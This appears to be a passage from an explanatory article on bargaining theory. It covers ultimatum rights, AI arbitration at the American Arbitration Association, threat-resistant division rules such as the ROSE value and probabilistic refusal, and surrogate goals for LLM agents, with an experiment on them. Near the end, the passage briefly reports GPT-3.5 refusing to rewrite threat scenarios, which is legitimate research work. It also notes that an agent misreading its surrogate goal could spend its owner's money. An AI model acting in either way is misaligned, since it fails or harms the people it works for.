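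When the rules allow some revision but not all, the result often falls between these two solutions. A negotiator never does worse by having more freedom to retreat from claims below the maximum. Suppose Ana claims $90 and Ben claims $50, and Ana may reduce her claim to as little as $60 while Ben can't reduce his. She then gets about $70 instead of $50. Strict orders not to retreat help Schelling's negotiators but are a handicap here. Ana needs only a small risk of collapse to make Ben accept a reasonable compromise, and she can't offer that compromise if her orders forbid it.

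Software could run this procedure by collecting the claims and probabilities and making the random draw. But Ana and Ben would have to accept a collapse as final, even though both would then want to reopen the talks. To choose their claims well, they would also need to know each other's preferences, including attitudes to risk.

### The right to demand a ruling

In many disputes, the parties can keep talking until one of them asks for a binding decision. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2023) adds this right to Abreu and Gul's model. Some people are justified, which means they have a good case for a fixed demand and never accept less. The others have no such case but can pretend they do. A justified Ana asks for a ruling as soon as she has the chance, for example when her evidence is ready. An unjustified Ana can bluff by asking at any time. Ben must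 then give in or contest the case.

Suppose Ana and Ben each demand $70. Asking for a ruling costs Ana $20, and she loses every contested case if her claim is unjustified. Ben gets $30 if he gives in. Contesting costs him $10 but gets him $40 more if Ana is bluffing. As long as Ana has any reason to bluff, one in four of her requests is a bluff in equilibrium. If she bluffed more often, Ben would always contest and she would gain nothing by bluffing. If she bluffed less often, Ben would always give in when his own claim was unjustified, and Ana would then bluff more.

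The share of bluffs equals Ben's cost of contesting divided by the $40 in dispute, so lowering that cost reduces bluffing. Ana also stops bluffing once the chance that Ben is justified exceeds 50 per cent, because the extra $40 would then come too rarely to cover her $20 cost, even if Ben gave in whenever he was unjustified.

The right to demand a ruling can hurt the person who has it. Ana can normally build a reputation just by holding out, but if she has this right, Ben may wonder why she hasn't used it yet. In the earlier example where both demanded $70, Ana's reputation started at 1 per cent and grew by 7.5 per cent a week. If a justified person gets the chance to ask for a ruling at a rate of 5 per cent a week, Ana's reputation grows by only about 2.6 per cent a week at first, so she is more likely to have to give way at the start.

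In this example, the effect reverses if Ben already thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that Ana is justified. An unjustified Ana would then ask for a ruling at a faster rate than a justified one, so Ben treats her not asking as evidence that she is justified. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the right to ask for a ruling can benefit an unjustified person only if their initial reputation is neither too weak nor too strong, and in some cases it never does.

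When justified people are very rare and many demands are possible, the right matters only if chances to use it come faster than Ana's discount rate. Their rate then replaces her discount rate in Abreu and Gul's formula. Suppose she and Ben both have discount rates of 10 per cent a week, and a justified Ana would get chances to use the right at a rate of 20 per cent a week. Her share falls from $50 to 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1) of the total, or about $33.

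In an earlier version of the model, Ekmekci and Zhang (2021) show that when both sides get frequent chances to demand a ruling, there can be equilibria in which neither builds a reputation and delay persists, however rare justified people are. Easier access to a court or arbitrator could therefore slow settlement. In Compte and Jehiel's model, an outside option stops people from posing as obstinate because leaving is better than giving in. By contrast, an unjustified Ana who asks for a ruling and loses ends up with $10, less than the $30 she would get by giving in.

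### AI arbitrators in use

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this was the first time a major arbitral institution had used an AI tool to generate awards. The association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the service now also covers commercial disputes, but only cases with two parties and no live witnesses.

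The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) apply only if both sides opt in. The parties submit their arguments and evidence and can comment on the AI's summaries. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. The parties never see this draft. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs the final award. The parties can agree to pause the case for 30 days or more to try to settle, and can choose at the start to make the award advisory. The association estimates that this process saves 35 to 45 per cent of the cost and 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

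The human arbitrator's role may matter legally. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI.

This is conventional arbitration, since neither the AI nor the human has to choose one side's figure. Claimants must state how much they want, and filing costs $2,500 whatever the amount, though a larger claim could damage a claimant's credibility. The association could test whether exaggeration raises awards by giving the AI the same documents with different amounts claimed and comparing the draft awards.

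Claimants may be able to run a similar test themselves. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched its Resolution Simulator, which lets one party to a construction dispute submit a case and get a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator's. The association suggests using it to plan a negotiation or consider a settlement. If the size of the claim affects the award, a claimant could also use the simulator to find out how much exaggeration would be most profitable.

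### What a more predictable arbitrator would change

An AI arbitrator that treats similar cases alike, and that people can consult in advance, could be easier to predict than a human. If it had to choose between final offers, the offers would move closer together. For a normal belief centred on $50, the formula gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the preferred award | Ana's proposal for herself | Ben's proposal for Ana | Gap |
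|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $75 | $25 | $50 |
| $10 | $62.50 | $37.50 | $25 |
| $5 | $56.25 | $43.75 | $12.50 |
| $2 | $52.50 | $47.50 | $5 |

Whether people would settle more often is less clear. *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of research on the subject, points out that uncertainty about the arbitrator should encourage settlement but also allows unrealistic expectations.

Suppose arbitration would cost Ana and Ben $5 each, and neither minds risk. If both expect a $50 award, any settlement that gives Ana between $45 and $55 is better for both than arbitration. But if Ana expects $60 and Ben expects her to get only $40, she will refuse anything below $55 and he will offer no more than $45. A forecast of the award that both trusted would remove this obstacle.

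Predictability also removes one reason to settle, the fear of a bad surprise. Someone with Ben's square-root utility would give up about 80 cents to avoid an even chance of $37.50 or $62.50, but only about 3 cents to avoid an even chance of $47.50 or $52.50. These amounts are small, but Ashenfelter and colleagues found fewer disputes when conventional awards were less predictable. They also found more disputes when disputes cost less. If AI cut the cost of arbitration from $5 to $3 per side, the range of settlements acceptable to both would shrink from $10 to $6. A predictable arbitrator is therefore most likely to increase settlement where over-optimism is the main obstacle.

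Private forecasts may not cure over-optimism. If Ana and Ben each run a simulation using only their own documents, hers may predict that she will get $60 and his that she will get only $40, which would make both more confident and less willing to compromise. If only Ana runs one, she knows more about the likely award than Ben does, as the claimants did in the experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues. It would be safer to run one simulation using documents from both, and show them both the result before they submit final offers.

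Forecasts could also affect whether the parties agree to use an AI arbitrator. If both expect the AI to award Ana $60 and a human to award her $50, Ben will refuse the AI unless it saves him at least $10 in costs.

Predictability is harmful if the arbitrator splits the difference, since both sides then know exactly what an extreme demand is worth. One remedy is to have the AI record the award it considers fair before it sees either side's demand. A simple program could then choose the final offer closer to that award. This would be easy when Ana and Ben are dividing $100, but harder in a dispute over building work, because the builder's invoice is both a demand and evidence.

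## Bargaining policies designed to leave threats unrewarded

An arbitrator can refuse to count Ana's threat to scratch Ben's car, but only if both have agreed to arbitration. If they negotiate directly or through AI delegates, they need a policy that works without anyone imposing it. They could ignore threats that nobody would carry out, turn down unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, or steer threats towards something harmless.

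### Fallbacks that people would really carry out

The Nash solution rewards Ana's threat to scratch the car even if she would be fined $10 for doing it and would have no reason to do it once the talks had failed.

One remedy is to accept a fallback only if each person is doing what is best for themselves, given what the other is doing. Ana would then leave the car alone, so the fallback is (0, 0) and the split is 50/50. If the talks collapse, Ben will get the 0 that the formula assumed.

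A general version of this idea uses a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each person an action and nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Traffic lights work like this, since a driver who sees red expects the cross traffic to be moving. Ordinary equilibria, in which people act without a signal, are a special case. Correlated equilibria suit software because a program can find one quickly, whereas finding an ordinary equilibrium can take impractically long.

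Choosing an equilibrium as the fallback is difficult because there are usually many of them. Suppose Ana and Ben are playing Chicken. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, they get nothing, and if they crash, each loses 100. "Ana goes straight and Ben swerves" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. So is a coin toss that decides between them, which gives each person 2 on average. All of these equilibria already produce the largest possible total, so there are no further gains to divide. The choice of fallback therefore determines what each person gets, and Ana could end up with anything from −1 to 5.

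Threats that cost nothing to carry out cause a similar problem. Without the fine, Ana wouldn't care whether she scratched the car after the talks failed, so scratching it would also be an equilibrium. The settlement could then be anything from 50/50 to 70/30, unless the rule also assumed that people don't cause harm when they gain nothing by it.

This approach also gives Ana a reason to change her own incentives. She could sign a contract to pay her brother $500 if the talks fail and she doesn't scratch the car. Scratching it would then be her best choice, and the threat would count again.

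To apply the rule, a mediator has to know what each person would do if talks broke down, and there is little evidence of this when most talks succeed. People with a good job offer or a strong legal case lose nothing by agreeing to the rule, but those whose only advantage is a threat they wouldn't carry out have no reason to agree.

### The ROSE value

The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, can be calculated without choosing among equilibria. It is based on what each party could gain by moving first against someone who only looks after their own interests, averaged over who moves first. Like the CoCo value, it assumes that the parties can pay each other.

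The hot-dog vendors from the CoCo example show how it works. If both go to the beach, the first earns $300 and the second earns $100. If only the second goes to the airport, they earn $600 and $80, which is the highest total. If only the first goes to the airport, they earn $240 and $200.

Suppose the first vendor moves first and chooses the beach. Without a payment, the second would follow and earn $100. The first can pay the second $20 to go to the airport instead, where it would earn $80, for the same total of $100. The first vendor keeps $580.

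Suppose the second vendor moves first and also chooses the beach. Without a payment, the first would join it there and earn $300. The second can pay the first $60 to go to the airport, where the first would earn another $240, leaving the second with $140. This arrangement produces only $440 in total, so the first vendor makes a counter-offer. The second goes to the airport and still gets $140, while the first takes the beach and keeps the remaining $540.

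Averaging the two cases gives the first vendor $560 and the second $120. In general, let T be the greatest possible total, and let S₁ and S₂ be the most that each party could keep by moving first, before any counter-offer. The first party gets

x₁ = (T + S₁ − S₂)/2,

where S₁ comes from choosing the action that maximises

(greatest total after the other side responds) − (most the other side could get for itself).

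Here T is 680, S₁ is 580 and S₂ is 140.

The subtraction makes some threats useless. In the earlier example, Ana can destroy $1,000 of Ben's property at no cost to herself, and under the CoCo value she gets $500 for having that power. If she used it, the total and the most Ben could get for himself would each fall by $1,000. The difference between them stays at zero, so under the ROSE value Ben owes her nothing.

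Giving everyone buttons that destroy other people's payoffs doesn't change the ROSE value, however powerful the buttons are, provided that pressing one is free and does the same damage whatever the victim does. If someone slightly enjoys pressing the button, the value changes only slightly. If a rival would give Ana $10 for destroying the property, Ben pays her $10.

### Why conditional threats still pay

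Most real threats depend on what the victim does. Suppose Ben has $100, which he can keep or give to Ana. Under the ROSE value he keeps it, even if Ana gets a weapon that would destroy $1,000 of his property whether or not he gives her the money. But suppose she can set the weapon to go off only if he keeps the money. If she moves first, his best response is to hand over the $100. If he moves first, he keeps it, and she gains nothing by using the weapon. Averaging these two outcomes gives each of them $50.

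A weapon ten times as destructive would give Ana no more than that, so she has less reason to build one than under the CoCo value. But she still gets half of what a successful robbery would bring her. If both people build such weapons, the outcome approaches a coin toss over who gets their own way completely.

It is hard to stop rewarding threats without also ceasing to reward useful offers. An employer can promise a builder $1,000 plus a $200 bonus for finishing by Friday, or $1,200 minus a $200 penalty for finishing late. The payments are identical, and whether the $200 counts as a bonus or a penalty depends only on what price is considered normal.

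The rule can also give very little to people who have something useful to offer. Suppose a baker has a loaf that will otherwise go in the bin, and a customer values it at $5. If the baker can only hand over the loaf or throw it away, and the customer can only pay, the ROSE value gives the baker next to nothing. A baker who expects this won't bake unless the customer agrees in advance to cover the cost of the ingredients. But if we describe the sale as an agreement that either side can veto, they split the $5 equally. Whoever describes the problem to the program therefore has a lot of influence over the price.

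When every outcome needs both parties' consent, a poor fallback matters only if it lets the other side demand more. Ana's $40 threat therefore has the same effect as under the equal-sacrifice solution. It gains her nothing if neither share can fall below zero, but raises her share to $70 if Ben can also pay from his savings.

Under this rule, both people always do at least as well as they would if a coin toss decided which of them got the best outcome they could have without making the other walk away. Negotiators could use this as a quick test without calculating anything. The coin toss is worth $50 each to Ana and Ben, so the Nash solution fails the test when it gives Ben $30 because of the threat to his car.

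If the parties can't exchange money freely, several settlements may satisfy the ROSE conditions, and the parties then have to bargain over which to use. They could apply the same rule to that smaller dispute, but nobody has shown that this always leads to a single settlement.

Both people also have to accept the rule and know what every option is worth to the other. Ana won't want to give up the $500 that the CoCo value would pay her for her weapon, so the rule seems better suited to an arbitrator, or to a marketplace that sets terms for all its users before anyone knows who will have the weapons.

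### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Ben can also protect himself without getting Ana to accept a rule. Suppose she makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to split $100, and he thinks $50 each is fair. If he rejects everything below $50, her best offer is $50. But if she offers $40, perhaps because she thinks she deserves $60, they both get nothing.

He can do better by accepting the $40 slightly less than five times in six. Ana then gets $60 when he accepts and nothing when he refuses, which averages just under $50, so she would have done better to offer an even split. The table shows the limit for other offers.

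| Ana offers Ben | Ana keeps if he accepts | Highest chance of acceptance | Average payoffs (Ana / Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 100% | $50 / $50 |
| $40 | $60 | 83% | $50 / $33 |
| $30 | $70 | 71% | $50 / $21 |
| $10 | $90 | 56% | $50 / $6 |

At these limits, Ana is indifferent between making a fair offer and making an unfair one, so Ben should accept unfair offers slightly less often than the limits in the table.

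The same method works against threats. Suppose a threatener gets g if the victim obeys, loses c if the victim refuses, and would get f from a fair agreement. The threat is unprofitable if the victim's chance of giving way is below

(f + c)/(g + c).

In the game of Chicken above, suppose Ben announces that he will go straight. He gets 5 if Ana swerves and loses 100 if she doesn't, and his fair payoff from a coin toss is 2. Ana can swerve with a probability of up to 102/105, or just over 97 per cent, without giving Ben more than 2 on average.

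| Chance that Ana gives way | Ben's average payoff from threatening | Ana's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | −1 |
| 97% | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| 90% | −5.5 | −10.9 |
| 0% | −100 | −100 |

If Ana gives way to threats 97 per cent of the time, Ben would rather toss the coin than threaten her. She needs to refuse only rarely because refusal hurts him so much. If he understands her policy and wants the best result for himself, he won't threaten her, and she will never have to risk a crash.

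The less a threat costs to carry out, the more often the victim must refuse it. Suppose Ana demands $70 of the $100 and says she will otherwise scratch Ben's car, for which she would have to pay the $10 fine. Ben can give way at most 60/80, or 75 per cent, of the time. Now suppose she demands $500 not to destroy $1,000 of his property, and using her weapon would cost her $10. Her fair payoff is zero, so he can give way at most 10/510, or about 2 per cent, of the time. If using the weapon is free, he must always refuse. The policy is therefore only slightly better than always refusing when the threatener has a cheap and destructive weapon, which is when the victim most needs protection.

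### What could go wrong with refusal

Ana must know Ben's payoffs to calculate the right probability, and he has a reason to misrepresent them. If his payoff from a crash is really −20, not −100, and she gives way 97 per cent of the time, he will get 4.25 on average by threatening her. She would have to give way less than 88 per cent of the time to deter him. Ben therefore gains by exaggerating how much he fears a crash, although most people playing Chicken try to look fearless.

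Ben also has to know Ana's policy and believe that she will follow it. Swerving is always better for her than crashing, so her refusal to swerve is also a threat she would rather not carry out. Software could help by making a random draw that neither side can predict or change. But the refusal has to be final, because a delegate that usually says yes would soon do so if asked repeatedly.

People can disagree about what is fair without trying to exploit anyone. If Ana sincerely believes she deserves $60 and Ben refuses her offer one time in six, they lose about $17 on average. If she believes she deserves $90, he refuses more often and they lose about $44. Ben could revise his idea of fairness after enough failed deals, but that would give stubborn people a reason to keep making him unfair offers. In a dispute over many issues, where people's ideas of fairness may differ widely, the losses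 could be nearly as large as if one side refused every offer.

Some opponents don't respond to incentives. A driver whose brakes have failed will go straight whatever Ana's policy is, and so will a program that its owner has forgotten about. Ana loses about 3 points on average by refusing to swerve for them 3 per cent of the time, and she deters nobody. Suppose everyone she meets would threaten her if she always swerved, but some would stop if threats became unprofitable. The 97 per cent policy gives her 2 against those people and −3.97 against the rest, while always swerving gives her −1 against everyone. The 97 per cent policy is therefore better if about half or more of her opponents respond to incentives.

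But if Ana always gives way to opponents who can't respond to her policy, others will try to look like them. For example, a company can put customers through to an employee who has no authority to offer a refund. The employee can't respond to a customer's policy, but the company that wrote the instructions can. So it makes sense for Ana to ask whether anyone who benefits from the demand could have foreseen her response and acted differently.

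A similar question helps to separate threats from ordinary warnings, namely whether someone would carry out the warning even if it had no effect on the recipient. A lender who repossesses a house after missed payments usually would, because the purpose is to recover money. Ana's plan to scratch the car makes sense only as a way to influence Ben. Some cases fall in between, such as a shop that sues over a tiny debt at a loss. The shop benefits from carrying out its warning, but only because doing so encourages other customers to pay.

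Even a well-informed threatener could adopt a policy of ignoring Ana's policy. Each would then wait for the other to adapt, much as in the races to commit described earlier. The arithmetic doesn't show that the victim must win. The victim's best hope may be that many potential victims adopt the same policy, so that a threatener can't respond to a refusal by finding an easier target.

### Directing a threat at something harmless

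Refusing to give in to threats doesn't settle what happens when a threatener carries one out. In 2016 Caspar Oesterheld, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, suggested giving an AI agent an extra goal that such threats would target instead of its original goals. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" for this idea in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

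*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates the idea with a business dispute. Suppose Ana wants Ben to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Ben instructs his AI agent to care as much about Ana burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out either threat would cost her $100, and the agent is equally likely to give way to either. But if it refuses and she burns the money, Ben's business is unharmed.

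Suppose Ben's departure is worth $300 to Ana and would cost him $400, the advertisements would cost him $500, and the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats.

| Ana's threat | Ana's average gain | Ben's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | $140 | $440 |
| Burn $100 | $140 | $240 |

Ana's gain is the same in both rows, so she has as much reason to threaten Ben as before. A surrogate goal reduces the harm when a threatener carries out a threat, but it doesn't make threats unprofitable. Because her gain doesn't change, Ana also has no reason to oppose the surrogate goal, which makes it easier to adopt than a policy of refusal.

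In this example Ana has no reason to prefer the harmless threat either. To give her one, Ben could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against his business. But if Ana never learned about the surrogate goal, or ignored it, his agent would respond to her original threat in a way Ben hadn't wanted. Alternatively, the agent could respond the same way to a harmless threat that costs Ana a little less to carry out. If burning $90 had the same effect as spending $100 on advertisements, she would gain another $4 on average by switching. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests a larger saving when the threatener isn't sure the agent will treat the two threats alike.

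Ana has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, even though she knows Ben doesn't. If she suspects the agent will ignore the harmless threat, she will go back to the advertisements.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled the model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it would give in.

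They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught a model to respond to harmless threats as it had to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a harmless threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and then asked for a response. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model never saw the harmless threat when it chose its response.
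- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely. The three-step procedure did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning worked better with the model's own earlier answers than with answers from the more capable GPT-4.

The researchers also tested for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was using that as a threat, so an agent with a surrogate goal should behave as it normally would. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they couldn't. It also lowered some models' scores on tests of general ability, while the other methods had little or no effect. The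 three-step procedure therefore looks like the best compromise, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that it gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These results come from old models. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier, and the other models they tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Current models would probably follow the simple prompt better. They would still need to avoid side effects, because an agent that misunderstands its surrogate goal could spend its owner's money preventing something the owner doesn't care about.

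The tests also avoided some of the hardest parts of the problem. In early trials, models often gave in even to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, so the researchers told them not to give in to such threats. Each scenario had an obvious harmless counterpart to the real threat, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment also didn't include a threatener who could decide whether to believe the agent and switch to the harmless threat.

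### Improvements that don't depend on changed goals

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way people bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Another is a simulated war. Two countries negotiate as they would have anyway, but if the talks fail, they run a simulation and accept its result instead of fighting. They need to agree only that a simulated war is better than a real one, not on a fair division of the disputed land.

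It is difficult to prove that an agent's goals have really changed. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for commitments that people can check afterwards by watching what everyone does. In one method, a token game, the players first promise to carry out a particular real action for each combination of choices they might write down. They then write down their choices, which mean nothing in themselves. A contract or the players' reputations can enforce the promise.

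*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In one version of Chicken, Ben can also concede completely, which gives Ana 8 and him nothing. He would never do this without payment, because swerving always gives him more. But if he promises to concede in return for a payment, both players can do better.

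| Written choices (Ana / Ben) | Original payoffs | Token-game payoffs | What the players promise to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare / Dare | −9 / −9 | −2 / −2 | Choose at random between both daring and both swerving |
| Dare / Swerve | 5 / 1 | 5 / 3 | Ben concedes and Ana pays him 3 |
| Swerve / Dare | 1 / 5 | 3 / 5 | Ben concedes and Ana pays him 5 |
| Swerve / Swerve | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | Ben concedes and Ana pays him 4 |

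Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The relative advantages of daring and swerving haven't changed, so Ana and Ben should make the same choices as before. If they do, nobody can lose. Each could expect the other to swerve in the token game, which would prevent them from agreeing on a single settlement in advance. As with surrogate goals, someone who successfully dares still gets 5.

The argument depends on people playing the two versions the same way. That is a natural assumption for perfectly rational players, but real people might dare more often when the worst result is −2 instead of −9.

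Players can even improve their outcomes by selling a bet. In the same game without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash totals 6, so payments between the players can't improve all the outcomes. But Ana and Ben can promise that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash and pay an outsider 24 from their combined 6. Each is left with −9, as if they had crashed. If the outsider expects each of them to dare one time in six, this promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point, and they can sell it before they play. They must not learn the price until afterwards, because it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks they are to both dare, which might change how they play.

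Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, with three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make choosing among the improvements harder, since a payment can shift the gains from one player to the other. A designer may therefore prevent a costly conflict but still leave the parties arguing over which method of preventing it to use.

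### When both sides would take part

An improvement that would help everyone if their demands stayed the same may tempt them to demand more. If Ana and Ben know that a failed negotiation will lead only to a simulated war, each has less reason to compromise. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Ben might therefore refuse to take part unless Ana can show that his participation won't increase her demands.

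That condition may be too weak. Suppose Ana demands 60 per cent whether or not Ben takes part, but would have asked for only 50 per cent if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. She has raised her demand because she expected the improvement to protect her, even though she hasn't responded to his decision. DiGiovanni describes a stricter condition that rules this out, but leaves open whether people would need to insist on it.

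Timing could therefore matter. If Ben gives his agent a surrogate goal first and then lets it set its own demands, the agent will treat harmless threats as real losses and bargain with the usual caution. If he sets the demands himself after learning that threats will no longer hurt him, he may ask for too much. DiGiovanni also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, even in a crisis when no human is available to give it.

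*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that can read each other's programs. If their original demands conflict, the programs renegotiate, looking for an outcome that both agents prefer to the conflict. Under certain assumptions, each agent has an incentive to use such a program and does at least as well as if it had given in completely. But each must expect that the other won't punish it for offering to renegotiate. DiGiovanni notes that the current method makes part of this offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation, and that the algorithm needs revision.

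Surrogate goals and probabilistic refusal can work together, because an agent with a surrogate goal responds to threats against it as it already responds to real threats. Suppose Ben's delegate gives way 75 per cent of the time when Ana demands $70 and threatens to scratch his car. Ana then averages $50, no more than a fair split would give her. Ben averages only $12.50, because one threat in four ends with a damaged car and no deal. If the delegate responds in the same way when Ana threatens to burn $10 of her own money, the same amount as the fine for scratching the car, she still averages $50. Ben averages $22.50, and his car is safe as long as she chooses the harmless threat.
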